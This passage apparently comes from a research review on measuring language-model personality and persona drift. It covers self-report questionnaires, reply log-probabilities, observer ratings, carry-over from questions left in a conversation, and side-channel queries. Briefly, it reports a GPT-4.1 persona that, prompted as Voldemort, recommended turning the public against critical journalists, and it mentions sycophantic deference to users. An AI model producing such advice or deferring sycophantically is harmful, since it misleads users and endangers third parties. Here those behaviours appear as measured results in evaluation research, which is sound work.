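Evaluators can also rewrite inventory items as concrete situations. Instead of rating "tends to find fault with others", the model might reply to a colleague whose report contains a small mistake, and a reader would score the reply. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn items from three inventories into 40 open-ended situations. To measure how alike two personas are, it compared the options they chose and the wording of their free replies on 150 further situational questions.

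These probes all add text to a conversation, often far more than a questionnaire does, so an evaluator who uses them partway through has to run them on copies of the conversation.

### Scoring replies that the model did not write

An evaluator can also measure which replies a model favours without having it write anything. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, did this with an existing dataset of 104 real queries from chat logs and advice forums, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had completed short questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply has the tag "agreeableness", for example, if people who scored higher on agreeableness tended to rate it as a closer match (a correlation of at least 0.30).

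The model's score for a trait is the average log-probability it assigns to the replies with that tag:

score(c) = (1/|S|) · Σ (1/|R(s)|) · Σ log P(r | s)

Here S is the set of queries that have at least one reply tagged with trait c, and R(s) is the set of tagged replies to query s. The inner sum runs over those replies and the outer sum over the queries, so each query counts equally. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.04 and a log-probability of about −3.2.

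Song and colleagues compared these scores with questionnaire scores in eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. For each model, they ranked the Big Five traits by each method and correlated the rankings, then did the same for ten personal values, such as benevolence and power. Long and short questionnaires agreed well with each other, with average correlations of 0.77 for traits and 0.74 for values. Questionnaires and reply probabilities agreed much less, with average correlations of 0.11 to 0.26 for traits and 0.28 to 0.31 for values. Ranking only five traits gives a crude correlation, and results for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, so the averages are more trustworthy than any one model's figure.

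In the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the trait an item belongs to explained 49% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% expected by chance. But the trait tags explained no more of the variation in reply probabilities than expected by chance. A consistently agreeable model should favour agreeable replies across many queries, and these models did not.

One explanation is that a model can identify which trait a questionnaire item concerns. When the researchers asked models to name the trait, they did well on the inventory items but scored close to chance on the tagged replies. The researchers then reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by traits fell from 49% to 24%, and its excess over chance fell by more than half.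 The new items may also be poorer measures of the traits, which could account for some of the fall.

A trait can rank low in the reply scores because its replies happen to be long or oddly phrased, since every extra token lowers a reply's log-probability. Dividing by length changed some of the correlations but left a significant gap between the two methods, and it does not correct for odd phrasing. A fairer score would subtract the average for the other replies to the same query, so that each tagged reply is compared only with its alternatives. The low agreement between the methods is good evidence that questionnaires miss something about how models reply, but some of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the reply scores.

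An advantage of this method is that the evaluator doesn't have to add a question to the conversation. Thirty turns into a conversation about a divorce, for example, the evaluator can calculate the probabilities of an agreeable and a disagreeable reply to the user's latest message. But the replies have to suit that conversation, so someone must write new ones and check that readers see the intended trait in them. The evaluator also needs access to token probabilities.

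### Self-reports that are stable but do not predict behaviour

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did the laboratory tasks in separate conversations. The researchers ran everything 27 times per model, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is).

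Instruction tuning reduced the variability of Big Five self-reports by about 40% in a comparison of six small models before and after tuning. But the self-reports hardly predicted behaviour. The researchers used studies of people to set an expected direction for each trait and task, such as more agreeable people conforming more. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the 235-billion-parameter Qwen did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

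This design could hardly have found a relationship within a single model. If a model's agreeableness is the same at every temperature and in every repeat, the differences between its 27 scores are noise and cannot predict conformity, even if the questionnaire is perfectly valid. Later data from Kocielnik and colleagues support this reading. They gave models the Big Five Inventory in two conversations with matching settings, and the scores for each trait correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, so the scores contained almost no reproducible variation that could predict behaviour.

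The results for assigned personas are harder to dismiss, because a persona should produce a real difference. Han and colleagues added agreeable personas to the prompt in three ways. Self-reported agreeableness strongly distinguished the persona from the default, with standardised regression coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4, compared with −0.05 to 0.32 for conformity. Similarly, a self-regulated persona raised self-reported self-regulation but did not reliably change how many cards the models flipped.

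Song and colleagues found the same split with demographic personas, such as a person over 80 or a left-wing voter. They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting shifts in values with real group differences in a European survey. A score of 1 means that two patterns of change point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for a 40-item values questionnaire and −0.03 for reply probabilities.

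A model's claim to be a particular character, even a firm one, is a poor predictor of what it will do. In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 test prompts whose answers another model judges against written criteria. It separately scores how fully a model speaks as a persona and how far its behaviour drifts towards harm. The researchers made GPT-4.1 play Voldemort in several ways, including examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and a two-sentence system prompt. Each version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given examples refused, while the version given the system prompt recommended turning the public against them. A model given a harmless persona, Curie, adopted it deeply with almost no drift towards harm.

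Personascope also shows that behavioural scores can depend on wording. With a leading question, 94% of the Voldemort answers met the criterion for rationalising the persona's claims, compared with 55% with an open question. On another item, the rate fell from 80% to zero. Berczi and colleagues now use the open versions for their main results. Their drift score covers mostly refusals and harmful values, so it would probably miss an assistant that had only become too agreeable to question a user's account of a marriage.

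### Questions about a specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used the wrong questions and made the comparison too hard by separating the questionnaire from the task. They used the four tasks described above to test both ideas on 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Their alternative to the Big Five came from the theory of planned behaviour, which treats a person's intention to do something as the most immediate predictor of doing it. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. The questions therefore name a specific strategy and task. For one item, the model rated from 1 to 7 the statement that it intends to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently over the next 20 rounds of the card game. Each task had two such strategies, for example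 loss-averse and gain-seeking play, or independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain.

Each model answered about both strategies under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, which gives 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. The behavioural score measured how closely the model's choices fitted the strategy named in the questions. The researchers calculated a correlation for each model and pooled the results. Depending on the condition, the task either followed the questionnaire in the same thread or began in a new thread with the same settings but without the questionnaire. The prompts never told the model to act consistently with its answers.

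| Task | Self-report used | Correlation in same thread | Correlation in separate threads | Agreement of behaviour between the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence judgements | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Conformity | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit association | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The first three tasks are volitional, meaning that a respondent can choose to follow a strategy. Across these tasks, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour when both were in the same thread, which is within the range found in people. The best Big Five traits had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07. When the questions and tasks were in separate threads, the correlation for conformity disappeared, but the correlation for confidence judgements mostly remained.

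Models varied widely around these averages. Of the 11, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.75 in the same thread, 0.65 in separate ones) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.38 and 0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation in separate threads. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. For confidence judgements, most of the correlation that remained in separate threads came from three models, which had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Seven models were at 0.15 or below.

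The high correlations also do not mean that a slightly stronger intention went with slightly different behaviour. On every task except the card game, the data formed two clusters, one for each strategy. A model can produce a high correlation by endorsing one strategy more than the other and behaving in a way that fits it better. When the researchers checked whether a larger difference in intention between the two strategies went with a larger difference in behaviour, the correlation was 0.46 for the card game but −0.02 for conformity. (They do not consider this check meaningful for confidence judgements, because the two strategies there are not opposites.)

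The negative result for implicit association probably has a similar origin. The models may simply have endorsed unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting, then sorted the words in much the same stereotyped way whichever strategy the questions had named. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people whose effort to suppress a bias makes it stronger. The models' stated intentions did predict their behaviour poorly, but this result can be explained without assuming that their effort backfired.

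Replacing the 27 settings with 30 assigned personas made self-reports more reproducible. For openness, the correlation between threads rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But models that had shown no positive relationship between self-reports and behaviour in separate threads still showed none.

### How the question changes the behaviour it seems to predict

Moving the intention questions to another thread changed the models' behaviour, but their self-reports stayed fairly similar, correlating at 0.59 between the two conditions. With the questions in the same thread, the models switched 0% of their answers to match the user after questions about independent judgement, and 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain. With no questionnaire in the thread, they switched 55%. Moving the questions should have made little difference if the models had a stable tendency to conform and the questions measured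 it.

This is carry-over. The questions and answers changed the models' later behaviour, which produced a correlation between the answers and that behaviour. Without the questionnaire, the influence disappeared and so did the apparent prediction. The effect of testing, which Solomon's four-group design isolates, was larger here than most of the tendencies an evaluator would want to detect.

The effect was milder in the card game. The models flipped an average of 8.1 cards after questions about loss-averse play, 18.9 after questions about gain-seeking play, and 8.9 with no questionnaire. They were already cautious without a questionnaire, so the loss-averse questions changed little. Stereotyped word sorting hardly changed in any condition, which is why its correlation with the questionnaire remained after the two were separated.

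Naming a strategy many times is close to giving an instruction, so some influence is expected. The ordinary Big Five Inventory, which predicted almost nothing about behaviour, also changed it. This is more surprising, because the inventory's items mention neither card games nor disagreement with users. With the completed inventory in the thread, the models switched 17% of their answers instead of 55%, and flipped 13.2 cards instead of 8.9.

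If an evaluator gave the assistant in the marriage conversation a Big Five questionnaire and left it in the transcript, a later test could therefore show less sycophancy than the user had been getting. The error can be extreme in some models. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 deferred most of the time, but almost never did when the thread included the intention questions about independent judgement.

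The experiment does not show whether the questions or the model's own answers caused the effect. Adding a condition in which the researchers supply the answers would help separate the two. The conversations were also short, with one block of questions followed directly by the task. After thirty turns about a divorce, the same questionnaire would make up less of the transcript and might have less influence.

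### When scores change and decisions do not

A measure of personality state has to follow changes, so the most relevant test is whether scores and behaviour change together. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models play 100 characters, each of whom went through 11 life events such as unemployment, marriage and divorce. The model completed the Big Five Inventory in character, read about the event, wrote a first-person reflection on it and completed the inventory again.

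The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that the inventory was detecting more than noise by the usual standards of reliability. Trait scores moved by an average of 0.10 to 0.24 points on the five-point scale after an event and a reflection, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 when the model took the inventory twice with nothing in between. When the researchers reworded the event, the average change kept the same direction in 80% to 93% of combinations of event and trait. After three unrelated turns of conversation, 63% to 85% of the clear changes were still in the same direction.

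The same characters also made ten decisions in concrete scenarios before and after each event. Changes in inventory scores correlated with changes in these decisions at only 0.003 to 0.105 across the eight models, and the correlation was distinguishable from zero in three of them. When both changed, they moved in the same direction 48% to 63% of the time.

Ten decisions are a coarse measure of five traits, which would lower the correlations even if the inventory were valid. Both scores changed in only 383 to 1,827 of the 5,500 combinations of character, event and trait. Changes are also noisier than levels, since each one contains the error of two measurements. Better decision tests might raise the correlations somewhat. But steady inventory scores are not evidence that decisions have changed too, because a model can write about a divorce, rate its character as more anxious in every later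 test, and still make the same choices.

The studies so far mostly compare a model with itself, under different settings, personas or events. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares different models with one another, so it doesn't rely on variation in one model's scores, which may be only noise. The researchers gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each questionnaire with an everyday task. For sexism, they counted stereotyped words in reference letters for men and women. For racism, they checked whether a model recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For moral values, GPT-4o judged whether the models' advice on everyday dilemmas upheld values such as care and respect for authority.

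Questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But the scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but still used many words about warmth and generosity in letters for women. Larger models often scored lower on racism than smaller ones in the same family but gave more unequal housing advice. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were so few models, but a questionnaire that ranked models usefully should have predicted their behaviour better.

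The researchers suggest that a bluntly sexist statement triggers behaviour that models learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. That would also explain how the questionnaire results can agree with one another but fail to predict the letters. The agreement would show only that the models respond to objectionable statements in similar ways.

### Whether people would do any better

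Broad traits also predict single acts poorly in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite human research in which correlations between personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, while intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. Someone can be agreeable in general and still refuse a particular request. On this evidence, a near-zero correlation between a model's agreeableness and its conformity on moral dilemmas is only slightly lower than a psychologist would expect.

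The results partly support this objection. The best Big Five correlations on the volitional tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, but the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals were 0.18 to 0.21, so the experiment cannot firmly rule out a relationship about as strong as the one found in people. The one sign of such a relationship across models was that those with higher average neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game. With 11 models and several traits tested, this could easily be chance, and another trait showed a significant relationship in the unexpected direction.

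Averaging over different acts can make a broad trait much more predictive. If a trait correlates at r with each act, and any two acts correlate at q, its correlation with the average of n acts is

r(n) = r · √n / √(1 + (n − 1) · q)

If a questionnaire correlates with a single act at r = 0.2, and acts correlate with each other at q = 0.1, the questionnaire's correlation with the average of 25 acts is about 0.54. The laboratory tasks also average many acts, but those acts are nearly identical. If responses to different dilemmas correlate at q = 0.8, averaging 52 of them raises the correlation only from 0.20 to 0.22. A personality state covers replies to many different messages, so a broad questionnaire might predict it better than it predicts behaviour in a card game.

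The objection is weaker against the other results. Song and colleagues averaged over replies to many different queries and still found little agreement with the questionnaires. They also checked that the comparison works for people. Participants' questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, even for participants whose data the researchers had not used to estimate the relationship. Identifying with a reply is a kind of self-report, though, so this is an easier test than predicting what people would write. The objection is also weaker for the reference letters and housing advice, which are much closer to the attitudes in the matching questionnaires than a card game is to neuroticism.

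A fairer test of a broad inventory would use many conversations that had pushed a model's character in different directions. The evaluator would give the inventory through side-channel queries, continue each conversation with a range of ordinary user messages, and compare the scores with readers' ratings of the replies. This test would include real differences for the inventory to measure and enough varied behaviour for it to predict.

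## Questionnaires and outside raters during long dialogues

Most of the comparisons so far measured a model once in each setting. To find out whether its personality shifts during a conversation, an evaluator has to measure it several times in the same conversation, using either the model's answers about itself or ratings from someone who reads its replies. Researchers who collected both found that the two methods gave conflicting results about whether the personality had changed.

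### Keeping earlier answers in view

Evaluators often put each inventory item in a new chat. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead kept all the earlier items and answers in the conversation, so a model answered item 50 with 49 of its own answers in the transcript. They gave a 120-item Big Five inventory to seven models, including GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama. To test consistency, they varied one detail at a time, such as the wording or order of the answer options, and gave the inventory with three versions of it. They then counted the items that received the same score in all three runs.

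Keeping the earlier answers in view usually raised the share of items that got the same score in all three runs. When the researchers reworded the options, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was 12% in separate chats and 70% with its earlier answers in view. When they reordered the options, the share rose from 12% to 59%, but when they reworded the instruction, it fell from 26% to 21%.

A stable character would make answers consistent in separate chats too, so the improvement must come from the earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, in which the model treats its earlier answers as examples for the next one. Suppose a model picks the second most flattering option for each of the first five items. It will then most likely do the same for the sixth, however the options are labeled, and three runs that start with similar answers will continue with similar answers. This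 kind of consistency is weak evidence of the model's character, and an odd first answer could affect the whole test.

The models seem to have differed in how much they copied. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on their earlier answers, and their results also changed when the items came in a different order. The GPT models coped better with reordering, and the researchers conclude that they drew partly on traits of their own. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo also showed extreme shifts in their scores between separate chats and a single conversation. Keeping the history made their answers more repeatable and also changed what they were. (Tosato and colleagues similarly found that history steadied the answers of large models only.)

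The researchers also propose a consistency measure, but it is poorly suited to detecting a change in personality state. It smooths the sequence of scores from each run, subtracts the run's average and divides by its standard deviation. It then fits a curve with an uncertainty band to each run and calculates how much the three bands overlap. Because of the subtraction, a run that scored one point higher than the others on every item would count as perfectly consistent with them.

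The conversation history in these experiments contains only test items. The results are a reason to be careful about leaving inventories in a thread, but they do not show how ordinary conversation affects the answers.

### One scale, two points of view

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured models during ordinary conversation. They were interested in simulations that use language models in place of people, which are only useful if a model keeps playing its assigned person. They gave the models personas with varying degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They chose ADHD because marked symptoms are far from a model's usual manner, and because an established questionnaire, the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, has matching forms for the person and for an observer.

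Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, played adults with strong, moderate or few symptoms, or received no persona. In one version of the prompt, the strong persona "frequently" struggled to pay attention and the moderate one "sometimes" did. Each model described a typical workday to a second model, which asked simple, open questions and gave no opinions. The 1,370 conversations were each 18 turns long. The researchers appear to count every message as a turn, which would make nine exchanges.

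The model completed the self-report form at turns 6, 12 and 18. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro read the conversation and completed the observer form. The score is the sum of 12 items, each rated from 0 to 3, so it ranges from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
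| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None assigned | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

For the strong persona, self-reports rose by 0.2 points while observer ratings fell by 3.5. The standard deviation of the observer ratings rose from 2.5 to 3.9, so the models kept the persona much better in some conversations than in others. Observer ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama, 1.6 for Claude and 1.3 for Gemini. No model's self-report for this persona changed by more than a point, so an evaluator who relied on self-reports would have missed both the decline and the differences between models.

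The researchers calculated that the conversation turn accounted for none of the variation in self-reports and 1.3% in observer ratings. These figures understate the decline because most of the variation comes from the very different personas the researchers deliberately assigned, and because two of the four groups started too close to zero to fall.

In a separate experiment, each model wrote one account of a workday and then completed the questionnaire. The gap between self-ratings and observer ratings was largest for models without a persona, which rated themselves 14.7 on average, while observers gave their accounts 2.19. Their self-ratings were closer to those of the moderate persona (18.5) than to those of the persona with few symptoms (1.2), although observers saw little sign of ADHD in the accounts written without a persona or with the few-symptoms persona.

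A score of 14.7 averages about 1.2 per item, and a rating of 1 means "just a little". A model that chose this answer for all 12 items would score 12 without having any of the symptoms. Mild agreement with everything could explain much of the gap, though the researchers did not test this.

### What stayed in the thread and what the raters read

If the completed questionnaires stayed in the conversation, the steady self-reports might just be copies of earlier answers, as in CAPE. *Stable Personas* doesn't state whether they stayed, in either its text or its appendix. They probably didn't, judging by a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which covers conversations about school days as well as workdays. In that study, the model completed each questionnaire in a separate branch of the dialogue, and the main conversation continued without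 the questions or answers.

Both papers seem to use the same open workday conversations. Pooling the first paper's results for the five model families they share gives the follow-up's averages for the strong persona, even though the papers list different versions of some models. The models therefore probably couldn't see their turn 6 answers when they answered again at turn 18, which would rule out copying as the reason for the stability.

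The two papers differ on what the raters read. *Stable Personas* says they scored the accumulated conversation, but the follow-up says they saw only the messages since the previous measurement. If raters read everything so far and gave it an average score, the strong persona's ratings of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would imply scores of 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 for the three separate segments, a fall of 6.1 points instead of 3.5. But raters may not average this way, because one vivid example of impulsiveness near the start could keep the score high for the rest of the conversation.

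A rater who reads only the latest segment can measure the model's current state better but has less evidence. If three exchanges contain no interruptions, for example, the rater cannot tell whether the model has stopped playing an impulsive person or has had no occasion to act impulsively.

### How far the raters can be trusted

Observer rating has the advantage of adding nothing to the conversation. An evaluator can save the transcript, have twenty raters score it a week later, and then have it scored again on a different scale. With no questionnaire item to cause carry-over or displacement, the errors come from the raters and from what the replies happen to contain.

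Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues checked their three model raters against five psychologists, who scored 20 of the single workday accounts without knowing the persona. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than disagreement between raters. It was 0.92 among the psychologists, 0.87 among the models, and 0.95 between the two groups' average scores, although the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.57 to 0.99.

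This is encouraging, but the 20 accounts ranged from almost no symptoms to very marked ones, and telling those apart is easier than noticing a fall from 17.5 to 14.0, the kind of change that matters here. The psychologists also didn't read any long dialogues. In the dialogues, agreement among the three models fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Some of that fall would happen even if the raters judged equally well throughout, because the conversations become more alike as the strong personas fade, and the same amount of disagreement then makes up a larger share of the variation. Raters may also find faint symptoms harder to score.

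Some raters also score lower than others. For the strong persona, Claude's ratings across the dialogues averaged 19.0, Gemini's 17.8 and GPT 5.1's 10.0. A constant difference between raters doesn't affect the measured change from one segment to another when the same raters score every segment. But if GPT 5.1's rating were missing at one measurement, the average would rise from 15.6 to 18.4, an increase nearly as large as the decline the researchers found. An evaluator should therefore compare each rater's scores only with that rater's earlier ones, or leave out segments that lack a rating.

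Using more raters helps with some of these problems. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025), 100 simulated people each talked with 15 observers, who played friends, relatives and colleagues. Each pair acted out five scenarios, and the observer then completed a 50-item Big Five questionnaire about the other person. The ratings became more reliable as observers were added, up to about five to seven, and changed little after that. Each observer had held different conversations, so averaging their scores also covered more situations, much as the definition of a personality state averages over possible user messages.

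GPT-4o played every participant in the main experiment, including the observers, so the observers probably shared many biases, and averaging their ratings cannot remove a bias they all have. The observers also took part in the conversations they rated, so they could influence the behaviour they were judging, which a reader of a finished transcript cannot do. Openness was the hardest trait to observe, perhaps because imagination and curiosity show less in what people say than talkativeness does.

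### Answering from the description

The simplest explanation for steady self-reports is that the model answers from its instructions. The persona description remains in the transcript, so at turn 18 the model can still answer the questionnaire as the described person would, without drawing on anything it has written since. The scores fit this explanation, since models playing the strong persona rated themselves 29.0 after a single account of a workday and 28.4 after a whole conversation.

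Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue that the model must have built a broader representation of the person, because its answers were consistent even on questionnaire items with no counterpart in the persona description, such as one about avoiding new challenges through lack of confidence. That may be right, but the model could have built this representation from the description alone, by inferring that someone who keeps missing deadlines probably has little confidence. So the consistency isn't evidence that the answers reflect the conversation.

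Huang and Hadfi compared self-reports with observers' ratings more directly. They assigned each simulated person a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Self-reports had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with these levels, while the observers' ratings had correlations of 0.55 to 0.86. Human readers then rated some of the same simulated people from their dialogues. The observers' ratings agreed with the human ratings more than the self-reports did on agreeableness (0.85 against 0.63), neuroticism (0.42 against 0.22), and openness (0.48 against −0.25). Self-reports agreed slightly more on the other two traits.

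So a self-report can match the assigned profile almost perfectly and still poorly describe how the model comes across. The human sample was small, and the comparison favours the observers because they read the same dialogues as the human readers. But the dialogues are relevant evidence, because a personality state concerns the replies a model writes and the dialogues contain those replies.

### Less room for the trait to show

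Observer ratings could also fall because the topic changes, even if the persona does not fade. Someone describing their morning has many chances to mention lost keys and missed trains. By the eighth exchange, the conversation may have moved on to a colleague's birthday, and an attentive person and a distracted one might sound much the same on that topic. Raters can score only what appears in the text, while the questionnaire covers attention every time.

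In one test, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues replaced the conversation partner with nine fixed questions. In the school version, these covered lessons, group work and homework in random order, with two standard follow-ups on each. Observer ratings of the strong persona fell by 4.0 points in open conversation but only 0.1 with the fixed questions. In the workday version, they fell by 3.0 and 0.1 points respectively.

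The researchers credit the whole improvement to the structure of the conversation, but the design does not support this. In the scripted version, they also added an instruction to the persona prompt to answer consistently with the persona's ADHD symptoms. Either change could have kept the ratings up. The questions were also rather pointed. For example, one asked the student to describe their inner experience and behaviour while a teacher talks for 20 to 30 minutes.

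A later experiment by some of the same researchers makes lack of opportunity less convincing as a full explanation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) put a very similar instruction about symptoms in every persona prompt. They told the conversation partner to keep to lessons, group work and homework, but let it ask any questions about those topics. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, held conversations of 28 messages, and four raters scored each block of four messages without seeing the other blocks. On a scale from 0 to 54, average ratings still fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last, despite the instruction and a roughly constant subject.

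In other conversations, the researchers repeated the full persona description at fixed points, showing it to the model for one reply only. Ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points between blocks separated by a repetition, and fell by 5.2 between the others. (The second figure includes the steep drop at the start, before any repetition.) The model could still show the symptoms at that point, but mostly didn't without a reminder. If the conversation had left no room for them, repeating the description should have made little difference. However, a reminder may also make a model bring up symptoms where they don't belong.

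The definition of a personality state, the sum of p(u) · T(u), helps separate the two explanations. Moving to subjects where ADHD rarely shows changes p(u), the probability that the next message is u, while answering the same message with fewer symptoms than before changes T(u), the average score of the model's replies to u. Ratings of an open conversation reflect both changes, but fixed questions in random order hold the messages constant and so mainly measure T(u).

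Both kinds of change lower the state as defined, but they call for different responses. Suppose the user in the marriage conversation stops making disputable claims. Raters will see the assistant disagree less and may conclude that it has become more agreeable, even if it would still challenge a doubtful claim as readily as at the start. To check whether the assistant has changed, an evaluator would have to send the same doubtful claim in copies of the conversation at turn 10 and turn 30, and have raters compare the replies.

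Fixed questions affect the level of the ratings as well as the trend. Students with no assigned level of symptoms received an average rating of 2.9 early in the open conversations and 6.0 early in the scripted ones. The extra instruction about symptoms may have contributed to the difference, but raters evidently cannot compare a model's character across two conversations without considering what the model was asked to do in each.

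### Self-reports with no description to repeat

Self-reports appear to change more when a model has no assigned persona. In *Stable Personas*, the default self-report (with no persona) of Gemini 3 Pro rose by 3.2 points between turns 6 and 18, and that of Llama 3.3 70B fell by 2.5. The average across all seven models hides these shifts because increases and decreases offset each other, leaving a net change of only 0.4. With an assigned persona, no model's average changed by more than 1.6 points. The default results rest on about 20 conversations per model, so the individual figures are uncertain, but they suggest that steady self-reports depend on the model having a description to repeat.

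In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) ran a controlled experiment on models with no assigned character. They asked groups of eight identical copies of a Qwen3 model to divide up a budget, which was a $10 million community grant in one scenario and $5 million for introducing AI at a company in the other. Half of the copies received a briefing that favoured one set of priorities, and the other half received a briefing that favoured another. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with others in their own half. Each copy completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, on matters unrelated to budgets, before and after these conversations.

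The researchers measured drift by adding up the absolute changes in the five trait scores. Drift averaged 1.68 in the grant scenario and 1.63 in the company scenario, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for copies that received the same briefings but never talked. The differences, 0.917 and 0.912, are modest. With two items per trait, changing one answer by one step shifts a trait score by half a point, so talking had about the same effect as changing two of the ten answers by one step each.

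The comparison group's drift came entirely from random token choice. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the software always picking the most likely token, the copies that had not talked gave identical answers both times, while those that had talked still drifted by 1.23 and 1.09. Without a comparison group, an evaluator who saw a drift of 1.7 between turn 10 and turn 30 might attribute all of it to the conversation, even though almost half could be noise.

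The answers also shifted in different directions depending on the scenario. Scores for extraversion and neuroticism rose after discussions of the community grant, and scores for agreeableness and openness fell after discussions of the company budget. It is less clear whether the copies' behaviour changed to match. In the company scenario, copies that had talked were less likely to go along with a majority, which fits their lower agreeableness. There was no such difference in the grant scenario.

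Another comparison by Zheng and colleagues suggests that most of the drift does not require a partner, although they conclude that social interaction causes it. Some copies spent the 30 rounds reasoning privately about the budget, with the same number of calls to the model. Their drift was 1.45 and 1.43, about three-quarters of the way from the drift of copies that did nothing to that of copies that talked. The remaining difference could be chance, since there were only five solo and eight social groups per scenario. A model's answers about its character may therefore shift largely because it has written at length about one subject, whether or not anyone replied.

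## Asking the question in a copy of the conversation

An evaluator who takes measurements at turns 10, 20 and 30 of a conversation needs to keep the first two from affecting the third. A side-channel query does this by putting each question in a copy of the transcript. Researchers have used this design to study secret-keeping, persuasion and long coding sessions as well as personality. Their versions differ mainly in the questions and in what the answers are compared with.

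### The procedure

To measure a model's state after turn *t*, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Save the transcript up to the reply at turn *t*, with the system prompt, the labels that show who wrote each message, the model version and the sampling settings.
2. Copy the saved transcript.
3. Add one question to the copy as the next user message.
4. Run the model on the copy, and record its answer or the probabilities of the answer options.
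5. Delete the copy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other question.
7. Continue the original conversation from turn *t*.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes software that saves and copies conversations, written for programmers who want to explore an idea without cluttering their main chat. It stores a conversation as a list of messages and makes a full copy of the list for each branch. If a branch shared the original list, a question added to the branch would be added to the original too. The software also labels each saved state with a hash, a code calculated from the text. An evaluator can recalculate the hash after a round of questions to confirm that the original has not changed.

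The question can be very short. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to persuade another, which played someone reluctant to accept a proposal. After each of the second model's replies, they asked it three yes-or-no questions in a copy of the conversation, such as whether it was more open to the proposal than before. They scored each answer by subtracting P(no) from P(yes), the probabilities that its first token would be "no" or "yes". If P(yes) is 0.7 and P(no) is 0.2, the score is 0.5.

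Adding the changes in these scores to the training reward raised the share of conversations ending in full acceptance to 52.5%, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained on outcomes alone. This suggests that the answers carry some information about the later decision, but the evidence is indirect because a reward can help training without measuring anything accurately.

### A worked example with 150 copies

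Each item of an inventory needs its own copy of the conversation. Putting all the items into one copy would protect the original conversation, but earlier items and answers would still affect later answers. Salecha and colleagues found that models recognise a personality test after a few items, and Sandhan and colleagues found that models imitate their own earlier answers.

Suppose an evaluator wants to track agreeableness in the conversation about the marriage, using 10 items in 5 wordings each. The checkpoints are before the first message, at turn 15 and at turn 30. That makes 3 × 10 × 5 = 150 copies with one question each. If the model's provider does not release token probabilities, the evaluator might sample each copy 20 times, for a total of 3,000 short replies.

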